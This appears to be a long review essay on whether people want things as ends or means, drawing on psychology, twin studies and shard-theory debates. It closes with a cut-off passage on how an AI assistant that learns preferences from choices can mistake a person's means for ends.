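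Schwartz's questionnaires cannot settle the matter either. They also provide little evidence for or against shard theory, because Schwartz defined values as goals that apply across situations. Respondents rate the importance of pleasure in general, so they cannot give one answer for when they are in the sweets aisle and another for when they are at the shop door.

### Asking people about their ends

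Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, ran a survey that did ask about ends. For each of 60 possible values, participants said whether they did not value it, valued it but not intrinsically, or would still value it even if it brought them nothing else (Clearer Thinking, *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?*, 2018).

Greenberg first taught participants what an intrinsic value is, then gave them a three-question quiz and asked them to define the term in their own words. He excluded anyone who got more than one question wrong or gave a definition that did not fit, which removed about 30% of the data. He had recruited many of the remaining 215 people through Facebook, so the percentages do not describe the general public.

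Of these people, 77% said they valued their own happiness for its own sake. In *How much should you change your beliefs based on new evidence?*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), Greenberg gave more figures. Among participants who did not identify as effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), 82% counted loving other people as an end, 71% the continued existence of beautiful things, and 69% the happiness of people they knew. If these answers are even roughly right, most people have several ends.

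The figure for beauty surprised Greenberg. When his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, asked whether it would be as high if nobody ever saw the beautiful things, Greenberg expected it to be lower. But he knew two people, both used to philosophical questions, who insisted that they valued beauty even on an alien world that no conscious being would ever see. The survey's wording was only that beautiful things continue to exist, so many participants may have pictured someone enjoying them.

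Byrnes took people's hesitation about unseen beauty as a hint that they had no stored answer. The number of people Greenberg had to exclude seems to support that interpretation, since anyone who constantly sorted their wants into ends and means should find the distinction easy to understand.

Neither observation is strong evidence. People may not know whether they would recognise their first teacher's voice until they hear it, even though the memory was there all along. They also use verbs correctly for years without being able to define one. But the hesitation does suggest that people work out some answers on the spot, and that a survey partly records how they reason when asked.

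This reasoning can lead people to mistake a means for an end, or an end for a means. Greenberg (2018), in *Value traps and how to avoid them*, imagines someone considering whether they would value a huge pile of gold coins for its own sake. They remember to rule out spending the coins on a pirate ship but forget to rule out making a gold statue of themselves, so they wrongly conclude that they value the coins as an end. The opposite error occurs in some social circles, where a person might say they cultivate friendships because friends make them more effective. Greenberg suspects this is often self-deception by people who feel that friendship is not an acceptable reason by itself.

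Moral judgements are a less direct test of whether people value things beyond their usefulness. Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*, asked 98 people how wrong it would be to destroy each of 22 things. Most came in matched pairs, such as an old forest and a new pine plantation, or a Picasso and a print of it. Across five studies, people judged it wrong to harm things that were beautiful, sacred, rare or old, and usefulness or economic value could not fully explain these judgements. But the participants were not considering an unseen world. They may also have called an object valuable in its own right because they already felt that destroying it would be wrong.

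Greenberg doubts that people often turn a means into an end. He describes someone who grows up associating a lack of money with a lack of autonomy, takes a well-paid job in finance, and realises after thirty years that the job has left them with hardly any autonomy. He calls this a value trap. When Wiblin asks whether such a person might by then want the job for its own sake, Greenberg says he cannot rule it out, but he thinks people usually fail to ask what a thing is for. He thinks that if they were made to consider whether useless money was valuable, they would probably say no.

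### Motives that outlive their origins

The personality psychologist Gordon Allport thought that means routinely become ends. When Allport (1937) wrote *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, many psychologists traced every adult motive to a few instincts. One theory used the parental instinct to explain both a mother's love of her children and a collector's love of bric-a-brac. Allport replied that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. He wrote that any remaining bond is "historical, not functional", and he called this independence functional autonomy.

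One of Allport's examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker, but he craves the sea more than ever. Another is a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when his high standards cost him money. A third is a student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up devoted to the subject for life. Allport also mentions the miser, as Mill did.

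He also cited experiments, but much of that evidence may concern habits rather than values. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when they were full. Other rats kept scratching their ears long after an irritant had worn off, and still did so a month after the experiment began, when a microscope showed no trace of irritation. These rats may have had habits that outlasted their purpose, as in the devaluation experiments, without valuing pressing or scratching. The banker is a better example of a value, because he would presumably look for another boat if his own sank. Allport later drew a similar distinction between routines that merely persist and interests that have become part of who a person is.

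Allport's 1937 paper leaves open why some means become ends and others do not. For example, people brush their teeth every day for decades without coming to love it. His best clue is that people tend to like what they do well, so a skill learned for an outside reason can turn into an interest. But people also practise what they already enjoy, so the interest could come first and lead to the skill.

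### Activities that feel like their own goals

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, try to specify when an activity comes to feel like an end. They propose that intrinsic motivation, the motivation to do something for its own sake, results from means-ends fusion, in which a person perceives an activity and its goal as one thing. Someone strolling in a park on a free afternoon would find it odd to be asked what the stroll was for. If the same path were part of their walk to work, they would watch the time and could easily say why they were walking.

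The theory names four causes of fusion:

- **Repeated pairing.** The activity and the goal have often occurred together.
- **A unique link.** The activity serves only that goal, and nothing else serves it as well.
- **Similarity.** The activity resembles its goal. Singing in a choir resembles making music more than selling raffle tickets for the choir does.
- **Immediacy.** The goal arrives during the activity or soon afterwards.

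Fusion leads the person to see the activity as a better way to reach the goal, and so to do more of it. It also makes the feelings that go with the goal spread to the activity.

Repeatedly pairing an activity with its goal resembles temporal-difference learning. In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley describe pigeons that peck for food and become visibly excited while still pecking, as if pecking were an end in itself. The other causes of intrinsic motivation in their theory go beyond this kind of learning. A simple learner would usually value an activity more if it led to two rewards instead of one, but in their theory a second goal can weaken an activity's link with the first.

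Some of the evidence for this comes from studies of eating. Children aged three to five ate less of a food, either carrots or crackers, after adults told them it would help them read or count. College students took almost 30% less of a vegetable dish when its label stressed health than when it stressed flavour. If people eat mainly because food tastes good, an extra reason to eat can make the food seem less enjoyable. The labels may also have suggested that the food tasted bad, since people rarely need to advertise the health benefits of food that tastes good.

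Fusion can happen with goals that psychologists usually consider external, including money. Fishbach and Woolley give the example of a gambler who finds pulling a slot machine's lever exciting because the activity is so closely tied to winning. By contrast, an employee on a long training course may want to grow but still experience the course as something to get through before a promotion.

The gambler example shows why fusion does not make an activity an end by the dependence test. If the casino announced that the machine would never pay out again, most gamblers would move to another one. Pulling the lever felt like an end, but they wanted to do it only while it might win them money. In an experiment that Fishbach and Woolley review, Melnikoff and colleagues found that people became more immersed in a simple tile game when clicking was more strongly linked to winning a bonus, which made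 it a better means.

*The impact of enterprise digital transformation on employees' intrinsic motivation* summarizes the theory and adds that fusion requires the goal to be active in the person's mind, and that goals change how people see activities but not the reverse. Both points distinguish fusion from other accounts of acquired ends. Because of the first, fusion with the old goal of earning a sailor's wages cannot explain why Allport's banker still craves the sea when he no longer needs those wages. The second conflicts with the view of Dewey and Byrnes, who also thought that an unpleasant means could make its end less attractive.

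### Rewards that come early

Woolley and Fishbach tested whether immediacy increases fusion in *It's about time* (2018). In one experiment, people looked for differences between two pictures. Some expected a bonus as soon as they finished, and others expected the same bonus a month later. They could then continue without pay. Almost 20% more people continued if they had expected the immediate bonus.

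In another experiment, people read for a bonus that varied in size and timing. An immediate bonus increased the number who kept reading afterwards by 35% compared with a delayed one, while a larger bonus increased it by only 19% compared with a smaller one. The team also made people more interested in watching a news programme by describing its benefit as more immediate, without changing the benefit itself.

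These results are hard to explain if people just weigh an activity's benefits against its drawbacks, because participants chose to continue after the bonus had ended. But a learner with cached values would behave in much the same way, because it discounts delayed rewards. *How early rewards influence choice* (2022) describes four experiments based on this idea. People chose a sequence of actions more often if a reward came early in it, as theories of learning without planning predict. Fusion and reward learning may therefore describe the same process, at least for the effects of timing.

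The usual measure of intrinsic motivation is also weak because it covers only a few minutes. It checks whether people continue a task after the pay has stopped, which is a rough version of the dependence test. Woolley and Fishbach sometimes measured whether people wanted to finish a story or find the last difference in a picture. Allport had cited experiments in which people who were interrupted went back to trivial tasks despite considerable opposition, apparently because the tasks were unfinished. Some of Woolley and Fishbach's volunteers may also have wanted to complete what they had started, and an immediate bonus may have drawn them further into the task without making them want to look for differences on another day.

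Woolley and Fishbach later studied goals that people had chosen for themselves. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* found that people kept their resolutions better when pursuing them felt like an end in itself. Someone who enjoys swimming is more likely to still be swimming in November than someone who only wants to be fit, even if both made the same resolution in January.

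### Working for points

Points are useful for studying means because an experimenter can create them and decide what they buy. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Hsee and colleagues had people choose between a six-minute task that earned vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned pistachio. Most chose the shorter task. For another group, the shorter task earned 60 points, which bought vanilla, and the longer one earned 100 points, which bought pistachio. Most of this group chose the longer task, though most also said they preferred vanilla.

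The points had no other use, so these people did extra work for ice cream they liked less. Hsee and colleagues explained this as an illusion of advantage. People can easily see that 100 points is more than 60, but they need some thought to compare an extra minute of work with a difference in flavour.

The points were a means that clearly distorted people's choices, but they had not become an end. Nobody would have worked for them if the experimenter had said there was no ice cream. People seem to have relied on a familiar rule, that more points buy something better, without checking whether it held. The woman who paced her kitchen to reach her step target may have begun the same way. To find out whether she had come to want the steps for themselves, someone would have to show her that the extra steps did nothing for her health and see whether she kept pacing.

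Games may be different, because many players care about a high score that they know buys nothing. The score acts as a reward because they have adopted it as a goal, but they might lose interest if nobody else could see it or if the game became easy.

### When payment weakens interest

In 1971, Edward Deci found signs that paying people to do something they already enjoy can make them like it less, the opposite of what we would expect if rewards make activities more attractive. He gave 24 students a set of blocks to assemble into shapes. In each of three sessions, he left them alone for eight minutes, when they could carry on with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing. He paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved in the second session, and paid nobody in the first or third. Between the first session and the third, the paid group's free time on the puzzle fell from about 250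 seconds to about 200, while the unpaid group's rose from about 215 to about 240. The study was too small to be conclusive, but it prompted many others.

Two years later Lepper, Greene and Nisbett chose preschool children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw in return for a "Good Player" award with a gold star and a ribbon. Others got the same award as a surprise, and a third group got nothing. A week or two later, the pens were available during free play with no award on offer. The children who had expected an award spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who got nothing and 18% for those who got the surprise award.

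In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments of this kind. Expected rewards such as money and prizes reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what people had to do to earn the reward. Praise increased that time by about a third of a standard deviation, though less reliably in children. Rewards for taking part in or finishing a task also lowered people's reported interest, but less than half as much as they reduced the time spent.

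Judy Cameron, David Pierce and their colleagues, whose earlier meta-analysis had been more favourable to rewards, disputed this one. They argued that rewards did harm only under limited conditions, mainly when people expected a prize for an interesting task and the prize depended little on how well they did it. They also argued that rewards for dull tasks could increase later effort. Deci's team replied that people have no interest in a dull task for a reward to weaken. Both sides accepted that some rewards make people less willing to do something enjoyable, but they disagreed about how often this matters outside the laboratory.

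Ordinary jobs seem less vulnerable. Fishbach and Woolley point out that adults expect to be paid for work and can lose interest if they aren't. Goswami and Urminsky found in 2017 that any drop in effort after a bonus was brief, as though people were taking a rest they felt they had earned. In an unpublished study, Woolley and Fishbach told online workers that their next task would pay extra. These workers predicted less enjoyment than workers offered no bonus did, presumably because the extra pay suggested the task was unpleasant, but they enjoyed it more.

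### Whether inherited reward can explain it

A simple learner that passes value from rewards to whatever precedes them cannot produce the result with the felt-tip pens. Suppose that drawing is worth 5 to a child, the award adds 10, and the learning rate is 0.5. On the day of the award, the child expects 5 and receives 15. The error is 10, so the value of drawing rises by half of that, to 10. The next time, there is no award, so the child receives only 5 and the value falls to 7.5. It then falls to 6.25 and continues towards 5 without dropping below it.

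| Drawing session | Reward received | Value of drawing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the award | 5 | 5 |
| With the award | 15 | 10 |
| First without it | 5 | 7.5 |
| Second without it | 5 | 6.25 |

The value never falls below 5, where it would have stayed if nobody had offered an award. Yet the children who expected an award went on to draw about half as much as those who never had one. Under the simple account, the result should also be the same whether or not the award was a surprise, because the award came after the drawing in both cases.

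Several richer accounts could explain the drop. In Byrnes's model, a feeling attaches to whatever the person is thinking about, so children who draw with the award in mind might attach their excitement to the award and not to the pens. That could explain why drawing gained no value, but some displeasure must also have attached to it for its value to fall below its starting point. The displeasure might come from disappointment when no second award arrives, or from the feeling of drawing on demand.

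Deci and Ryan prefer a version of the last explanation. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* describes their view that people have basic needs for competence and for autonomy, meaning a sense that their actions are their own. This view also fits findings that don't involve awards. Deadlines and surveillance weaken interest, while choice and positive feedback strengthen it. Shard theory and Byrnes's model could accommodate these needs as innate sources of reward. The researchers' award would then be only part of the reward the brain receives, and a child who felt controlled might learn to value drawing less.

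Fishbach and Woolley argue that the award diluted the link between drawing and self-expression by giving the children another goal. This explanation also fits the results of the children who received a surprise award, since they had no such goal while they drew. The view that adopted goals act as rewards fits these results too. A child who draws to win an award may come to judge drawing by whether it wins one, and then an ordinary drawing falls short.

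Suppose a teacher stands over children while they draw but offers them no reward. If their interest falls, a loss of autonomy is the most direct explanation, but a supporter of fusion could answer that pleasing the teacher had become a second goal. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to ask the children what they were trying to do as well as how free they felt.

On any of these accounts, an activity that began as an end can become a means. This is the reverse of what happened to Mill's miser, and theories in which value only passes back from rewards do not predict it.

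### Ends by degree

Fishbach and Woolley treat intrinsic motivation as a matter of degree. In their view, most activities lie between pure means and pure ends, depending on how easily the person can separate the activity from what it achieves. For example, an employee who happily takes a report home to finish still expects to be paid at the end of the month.

The effect of having extra reasons to act depends on whether those reasons work together. Amy Wrzesniewski and colleagues found that cadets at West Point, the American military academy, who wanted both to develop themselves and to get a better job were less likely to graduate than those who wanted only to develop themselves. But Adam Grant found that paid firefighters who enjoyed their work and also wanted to help people signed up for more overtime than those who had only one of these motives. Fishbach and Woolley suggest that an added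 goal does harm when it draws attention away from the original reason for acting. The researchers did not assign the cadets' motives, though, so those who also wanted a better job may have differed in other ways.

Barry Schwartz and Wrzesniewski (2019), in *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, object to the usual division between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation for another reason. They argue that it treats the relation between a means and its end as essentially arbitrary, as if any activity could be attached to any prize. That fits pressing a key for money quite well, but not a doctor who works hard to cure her patients. She is aiming at a result, and she may not enjoy the work at three in the morning, but curing people is what medicine is for. Calling her motivation extrinsic would group her with a colleague who cares only about the salary.

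Other psychologists also recognise stages between the two extremes. In *Brick by Brick*, Ryan and Deci (2019) recount how their theory began with intrinsic motivation and grew to include internalisation, the process by which people make outside demands their own. A boy may first tidy his room to avoid a scolding, later because he would feel guilty otherwise, and later still because he thinks order matters. By then he no longer needs anyone to make him tidy, but he may still not enjoy it, in which case psychologists would not call it intrinsically motivated.

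A scale of this kind does not by itself refute the split between ends and means, because a motive can mix the two in any proportion. An employee may want to go to work partly for the pay and partly for the work itself. If the pay stopped, she might come in one morning a week instead of five days. The part of the want that remained would be terminal and the part that disappeared would be instrumental. A change in the mixture would move her along the scale.

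Fusion theory describes something that this mixture leaves out. The gambler finds pulling the lever exciting but may have no separate desire to pull it without the chance of money. The scale measures how closely an activity feels joined to its goal, so an activity can score high and still fail the dependence test completely. Someone can also want a thing for its own sake without any such feeling, like a mother who sits up all night with a sick child and wishes the night were over.

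## Are any human ends fixed by the genes?

A mother who sits up all night with a sick child seems to want the child to get well for its own sake. An obvious evolutionary explanation is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants. If evolution had given everyone a fixed list of such ends, the split between ends and means would have a biological basis. The ends on the list would be terminal by origin, because nobody would have come to want them by first wanting something else, and people would have derived their other wants from them.

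Natural selection could also have produced caring parents less directly. A brain might start with only a simple reward for seeing a baby smile, and most parents might learn to care about their children from there. Which of these happened depends partly on what genes can build into a brain.

### Concepts that genes cannot locate

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) argued that genes cannot directly make people afraid of death. He started from a similar problem in AI. Engineers who wanted a system to value trees could expect it to learn what a tree is during training. But before training, they could not know which parts of the network would represent trees, so they could not yet write a program that checked those parts and rewarded the system for trees.

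Turner thinks genes cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear, because a child has to learn what death is, and the concept probably ends up in different neurons in different children. But nerves from the eye arrive in a predictable place, so genes could specify a circuit that responds to a cute face with reward.

Turner concluded that genes mostly specify simple rewards and the general machinery of learning, and that genes could not directly reward thoughts about family, power or status. He added that no innate circuit could make people confuse terminal goals with instrumental ones, because the circuit would first have to recognise a goal. Pope expected that confusion to come from how people learn.

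The argument has three premises:

- People learn abstract concepts in brain tissue whose fine wiring the genes do not fix.
- It is therefore impossible to predict where in a brain such a concept will form.
- Genes can make people want something abstract only by specifying a circuit that finds the concept.

The first premise has good support. Byrnes points out that people have about 25,000 genes and roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genes cannot specify each connection individually. These numbers alone do not rule out that genes determine how neurons connect, because a short program can produce a long and orderly output.

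For the second premise, Turner cites people who are blind from birth. Their brains assign functions to regions differently, so a circuit that targeted the location where sighted people have the concept of a person would probably miss it. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. One reader replied that scientists don't know how the brain's layout relates to what it computes, so the difference in layout might not matter.

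The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because genes might influence a concept without knowing where it is.

### Ways around the obstacle

A newly hatched chick follows its mother, although its genes cannot specify what she looks like. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, explains this by proposing that the chick is born with a crude detector for large things that move nearby. Normally, such a thing is nearly always a parent, but if a person or a glider is there instead, the chick follows that. The detector is needed only until the chick has learned to recognise its parents. Cannell thinks people acquire sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy in a similar way, starting from simple signs such as body shape or tone of voice.

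Turner accepts that imprinting works like this but notes that it relies on things the chick can see. He could not think of a simple sign that would reliably identify something like being cheated.

Another critic suggested that the signs could come from inside the body. Animals had circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting the signals those circuits produce. The thought of an armed stranger can then set off the old fear response, even though no gene specifies where the brain represents the concept of a weapon. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed these circuits, but he knew of no evidence that they give genes access to concepts as abstract as death.

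Genes might also specify a concept by examples. Death, for example, follows grave illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves others unable to do anything. A circuit could search the brain for the concept that best fits those examples. Pope doubted this, because adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. He thought people could work out that dying would be bad for everything else they care about. If he is right, wanting to stay alive is at least partly instrumental.

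Even fears that look innate, such as the fear of snakes and spiders, may be partly learned. According to a comment on Turner's essay, newer research suggests that people are born inclined to notice the shapes of these animals, which gives them more chances to learn to fear them. Psychologists used to think that people are born with the fear itself.

An innate detector could lead to a want in two ways. A face detector might produce reward, so that a baby learns to value its parents much as it learns to value juice. Or it might help the baby form the concept of a parent and mark that concept as something to care about. In the second case, the want would come almost directly from the genes, and the baby would have to learn only who its parents are. Natural selection could have produced either arrangement, and the chick example fits both.

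Turner has become less sure of his conclusion. In 2022 he put the chance that genes reach several such concepts at 3% to 8%, changing the figure as he talked to critics and read more. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, after researchers found a way to steer what an artificial network learns into chosen parts of it. If brains do something similar, which Turner said was unclear, genes could carry rough information about where a concept will form.

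### Miller's case from heredity

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that the same reasoning would wrongly rule out genes building hearts and spines, since genes have no access to the finished organs either. A genetic variant that leads to a slightly better heart spreads, however complicated the path from gene to organ, and he sees no reason why values should be different. In *The heritability of human values* (Miller, 2022), he calls shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" theory, meaning that it posits a few innate rewards and attributes almost everything else to learning.

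Miller's main evidence comes from behaviour genetics, which compares relatives to learn why people differ. Researchers have found some genetic influence on nearly every psychological trait they can measure reliably. His examples include tastes in food, sexual jealousy, attitudes to dishonesty, vegetarianism, religious belief and political views. Growing up in the same home seems to matter much less. If children learned their values mainly from rewards and punishments at home, children raised together should end up alike whatever their genes.

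Other work supports him on the influence of genes. Twin studies across different cultures have put the heritability of political attitudes between 0.30 and 0.64, according to *Political Attitude and Fertility*. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports heritabilities for conservatism of 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women from one large American study. It also reports 0.56 from a study of twins who grew up apart, most of whom had no shared home to make them alike. *The winding roads to adulthood* reports a heritability of 0.53 for concern for the environment in its sample of young adults.

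Miller understates the effect of upbringing. He says a 2015 meta-analysis of almost 18,000 human traits showed that a shared home typically has a negligible effect. *Missing compared to what?* reports that the analysis found a small average effect of 0.17, compared with 0.49 for genes.

Some values also depend on upbringing more than others. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, studied 1,440 German families with twins who were about 15, 21 or 27 years old. Because they also surveyed parents and other siblings, they could separate influences that ordinary twin studies combine. Parents seemed to pass on authoritarianism, a preference for order and established conventions, through the home as well as their genes. They found no clear sign that the home had this influence on social dominance orientation,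 a preference for some groups to rank above others.

Miller's third argument rests on the finding that genetic influence often increases as people grow up. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. In one study of conservatism, genetic influence appeared only after the age of 20. If genes only set up a few rewards at birth and experience did the rest, he reasons, genetic influence should fade with age.

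The evidence for values is mixed, however. Kandler and colleagues predicted that genetic influence on both attitudes would rise between ages 15 and 27, but found no reliable change. For authoritarianism, the influence of surroundings that only the twins shared grew instead. The team used just four questions for each attitude and compared people of different ages instead of following the same people, so they could have missed a modest rise.

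### What heritability measures

Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait within a group that is associated with genetic differences between its members. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people.

In an earlier study that Kandler and colleagues describe, identical twins' scores for authoritarianism had a correlation of 0.88 and fraternal twins' scores had a correlation of 0.60, after correction for measurement error. A correlation of 1 would mean that twins always matched, and 0 that they were no more alike than strangers. If both kinds of twin share their surroundings to the same degree, the gap of 0.28 must come from the extra half of the genes that identical twins share. Doubling it gives the effect of all the genes:

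heritability = 2 × (0.88 − 0.60) = 0.56

shared surroundings = 0.88 − 0.56 = 0.32

everything else = 1 − 0.88 = 0.12

The last figure covers whatever makes identical twins differ, such as separate friends or an illness. In most studies it also includes measurement error, as *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* explains.

The calculation assumes that parents pair up at random, but in this study the authoritarianism scores of the twins' mothers and fathers correlated at 0.45. When parents are alike, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, so the calculation underestimates the effect of genes and overestimates the effect of shared surroundings.

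A heritability of 0.56 for authoritarianism describes differences between people, not the share of any one person's authoritarianism that genes fix. Genes are the reason nearly everyone is born with two feet, yet the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because most people with fewer lost one through an accident or illness. Heritability can also change while the genes stay the same. If a country makes sure all its children eat well, differences in diet stop affecting height, and genes account for a larger proportion of the remaining differences.

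An end that evolution had fixed firmly in everyone would vary little between people, so its heritability could be close to zero. Twin studies explain why one person is more religious or more conservative than another, but they cannot show whether all people share an innate end, such as their children's survival.

They also provide little evidence about whether people want a thing as an end or as a means. One of the statements that Kandler and colleagues used to measure authoritarianism is that obedience, discipline and virtue are the keys to the good life. Anyone who agrees with it is endorsing obedience as a means. Genes might affect how much people fear disorder, for instance, and so how useful obedience seems to them.

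### How a heritable value could be learned

Pope was surprised that anyone read shard theory as a denial of heredity. In his reply to Miller, he guessed that genes account for about half of the differences between people in a typical trait, including values. He thought shard theory rules out extreme genetic determinism but makes no other firm prediction about how heritable values are. The theory concerns how genes influence values when they cannot access learned concepts.

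Mathematical ability is heritable, but early humans had no use for algebra, so Turner thinks it unlikely that evolution built in a circuit for it. Genes may instead affect how fast certain brain areas learn, and those areas may later prove useful for mathematics. Playing basketball is an even less direct case, since it probably runs in families largely because height does.

Genes could influence values through temperament in much the same way. Twin studies have found that some genetic differences affect both values and personality. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, added up many small genetic differences linked to neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low. People's totals were related to their answers across Schwartz's whole circle of values. People who worry more may find safety more rewarding, and so learn to value it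 more.

People also choose their surroundings. *Great minds think different* summarises an account by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in which genes affect children's traits, the traits lead them into different lives, and those lives make some political views more appealing than others. Byrnes offers a similar explanation for why heritability can rise with age. Suppose Alice's innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas attractive to her, but she has a sheltered childhood and never hears any. As an adult, she meets more people and reads more widely until she comes across these ideas and finds them convincing. Byrnes says he does not know what kind of innate reward could have this effect.

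Miller also argues that many heritable traits appear only at certain stages of life, such as sexual orientation at puberty. Byrnes agrees, but doesn't count this against his view, because he thinks innate rewards change as the body matures. He also accepts Miller's evidence that genes affect the whole cortex. He thinks genes lay out the large-scale connections between brain areas, which biases each area towards learning particular kinds of pattern, but the person still has to learn the patterns.

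A built-in value and one learned from innate rewards could produce the same correlations between twins, but the two would differ if surroundings changed enough. If someone never encountered authoritarian ideas, a built-in preference for them should still emerge, whereas a learned one should not. Twins, even those raised in different families in the same country, seldom grow up in surroundings different enough to test this.

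A reader of Turner's essay suggested looking for a gene whose only effect was to change how people think about something abstract, such as seeking power. Such a gene would suggest that genes can control individual concepts. Peter Hatemi and colleagues searched the genomes of people in Australia and Sweden for variants linked to political ideology and found none with a reliable effect. They expect thousands of variants to contribute a tiny amount each. This is some evidence against simple genetic switches for political values, but not against innateness in general, since the heart is innate and its development also depends on many genes.

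### Innate social drives

Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes cannot locate learned concepts, but he thinks the innate rewards are more elaborate than Pope and Turner's word "crude" suggests. In his reply to Miller, he mentions liking a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and thousands of other things, none of which has its own gene. Genes influence what he likes through his senses of taste and beauty, and the rest comes from experience. For example, he would probably like the river a little more if he had had his first kiss beside it. He guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

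He thinks some of these circuits concern other people. Crude innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs that someone is nearby. Their signals train another circuit to predict when a person is present, and in time that circuit also responds to the mere thought of a friend. Learning links the circuit to the concept of a friend, so the genes don't have to specify that link. If this is how the brain works, Turner's third premise is too strong.

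In 2025 Byrnes described two rewards that could depend on such a circuit. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval reward makes it pleasant to think that people one likes or admires would think well of what one is doing. Because both respond to thoughts, they can operate when nobody is watching. A woman who returns a lost wallet may feel proud even if she never tells her friends, because she knows they would approve. For the same reason, people can escape the discomfort of someone's suffering by not thinking about it.

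Byrnes inferred these drives largely from everyday behaviour and general knowledge of the brain, so they are still a hypothesis. If they exist, care for other people is more basic than it is in a theory that starts from sugar and warmth. A father could come to care about his daughter without first wanting her smiles or her help in old age. His concern would still be learned, since he would have to find out who she is and what makes her happy. Like the baby's want for juice, it would come from an innate reward and not from another want, so whether it is terminal by origin depends on whether wants learned this way count.

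Approval reward can also produce ends that no longer have much to do with approval. Byrnes gives the example of his own wish to act with integrity. He traces it to social drives and the situations he has been in, but he now feels some desire to act with integrity even when he is certain that nobody would catch him acting without it. Imagined approval may help sustain the wish without being his goal.

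### Values learned through language and culture

The AI researcher Beren Millidge agrees with much of shard theory, but he thinks most human values come from a long social process. Large groups hold together only if their members accept some rules for treating one another. Over generations, people have built such rules into the way they talk, and children absorb them by learning which words go together, much as a language model learns from text. A girl who often hears "fair" alongside "good" may come to favour justice before she knows what a court is.

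Innate drives still matter in this account because they anchor the network of words. "Hurt" and "kind" connect fairly directly to feelings that a small child already has, and more abstract words gain their appeal by association with words like these. Millidge thinks the brain's reward learning works on abstract concepts that the cortex has already formed by prediction. That would explain how people can value justice as well as sweetness. It would also help explain how a child can learn from a story that stealing is wrong, which is difficult to explain with shard theory.

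Byrnes doubts that words themselves are so important. Many words have two meanings, and people can easily value one and not the other. Some people also have clear values that they struggle to put into words. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in general, which language helps people to form and share. That weakens his claim about language but not his claim about culture.

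They also disagree about status. Byrnes puts impressing one's friends in the same category as eating when hungry. Millidge accepts that status is an innate reward, but he thinks people mostly pursue it through values learned from their culture. For example, a banker may seek respect by making money, while a monk may seek it by giving money away.

The twin studies provide little evidence for or against Millidge's view because researchers usually compare twins within one culture. A value that the culture gives to everyone raises the average without making twins more alike than other pairs of people. Comparisons between cultures can reveal such effects, even in abilities that seem innate. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In a study from the 1960s, American students judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth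 longer than the other, but the illusion had no measurable effect on San foragers in the Kalahari. The researchers suspected that growing up among square corners produces the illusion. This is evidence about vision rather than values, but if culture can change how long a line looks, it would be surprising if it did not also affect people's ideas of a good life.

If Millidge is right, a society can take up a value because it is useful, while its members learn it as an end in itself. People may have come to value honesty because it helped them trade and live together. But a boy whose parents tell him that lying is wrong, without saying why, learns to value honesty for itself from the start, and may not notice that it is also useful until he is an adult.

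## What goes wrong when a learner mistakes a person's means for ends

Even if the brain stores ends and means in the same way, the difference matters to anyone who tries to infer what a person wants from their choices and help them get it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI assistant that learns Alice's tastes from her choices. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Alice makes the same choice in both cases, so watching her repeat it won't show the assistant which reason she has.

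### Reward mixed with value

Marklund and colleagues use the reward function to represent a person's ends. If Alice eats vegetables only for her health, eating them has a low reward but a high value, because of the good health she expects later. A learner conflates the two when it credits a situation with reward because of what the situation leads to. The degree of conflation is a number, β:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

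A score of 0 means the learner has not mistaken means for ends, and a score of 1 means it has mistaken the value function for the reward function. Multiplying all the learned rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not affect the score, because the best course of action stays the same.

The paper's main example has three situations, which could describe a woman who loves mountain summits and lets an AI assistant plan her days. At home she waits for good weather, with a reward of 0. Climbing is cold and exhausting, with a reward of −1. The summit has a large reward, M. Each day at home there is a small chance, ε, that the weather lets her set out, so she waits 1/ε days on average. After a day's climbing she spends a day at the summit, and then she is back at home. She can also stay on the slope as long as she likes.

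Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An average trip then takes 100 days of waiting, one of climbing and one at the summit. She earns 99 in 102 days, or about 0.97 a day, which is the best she can do.

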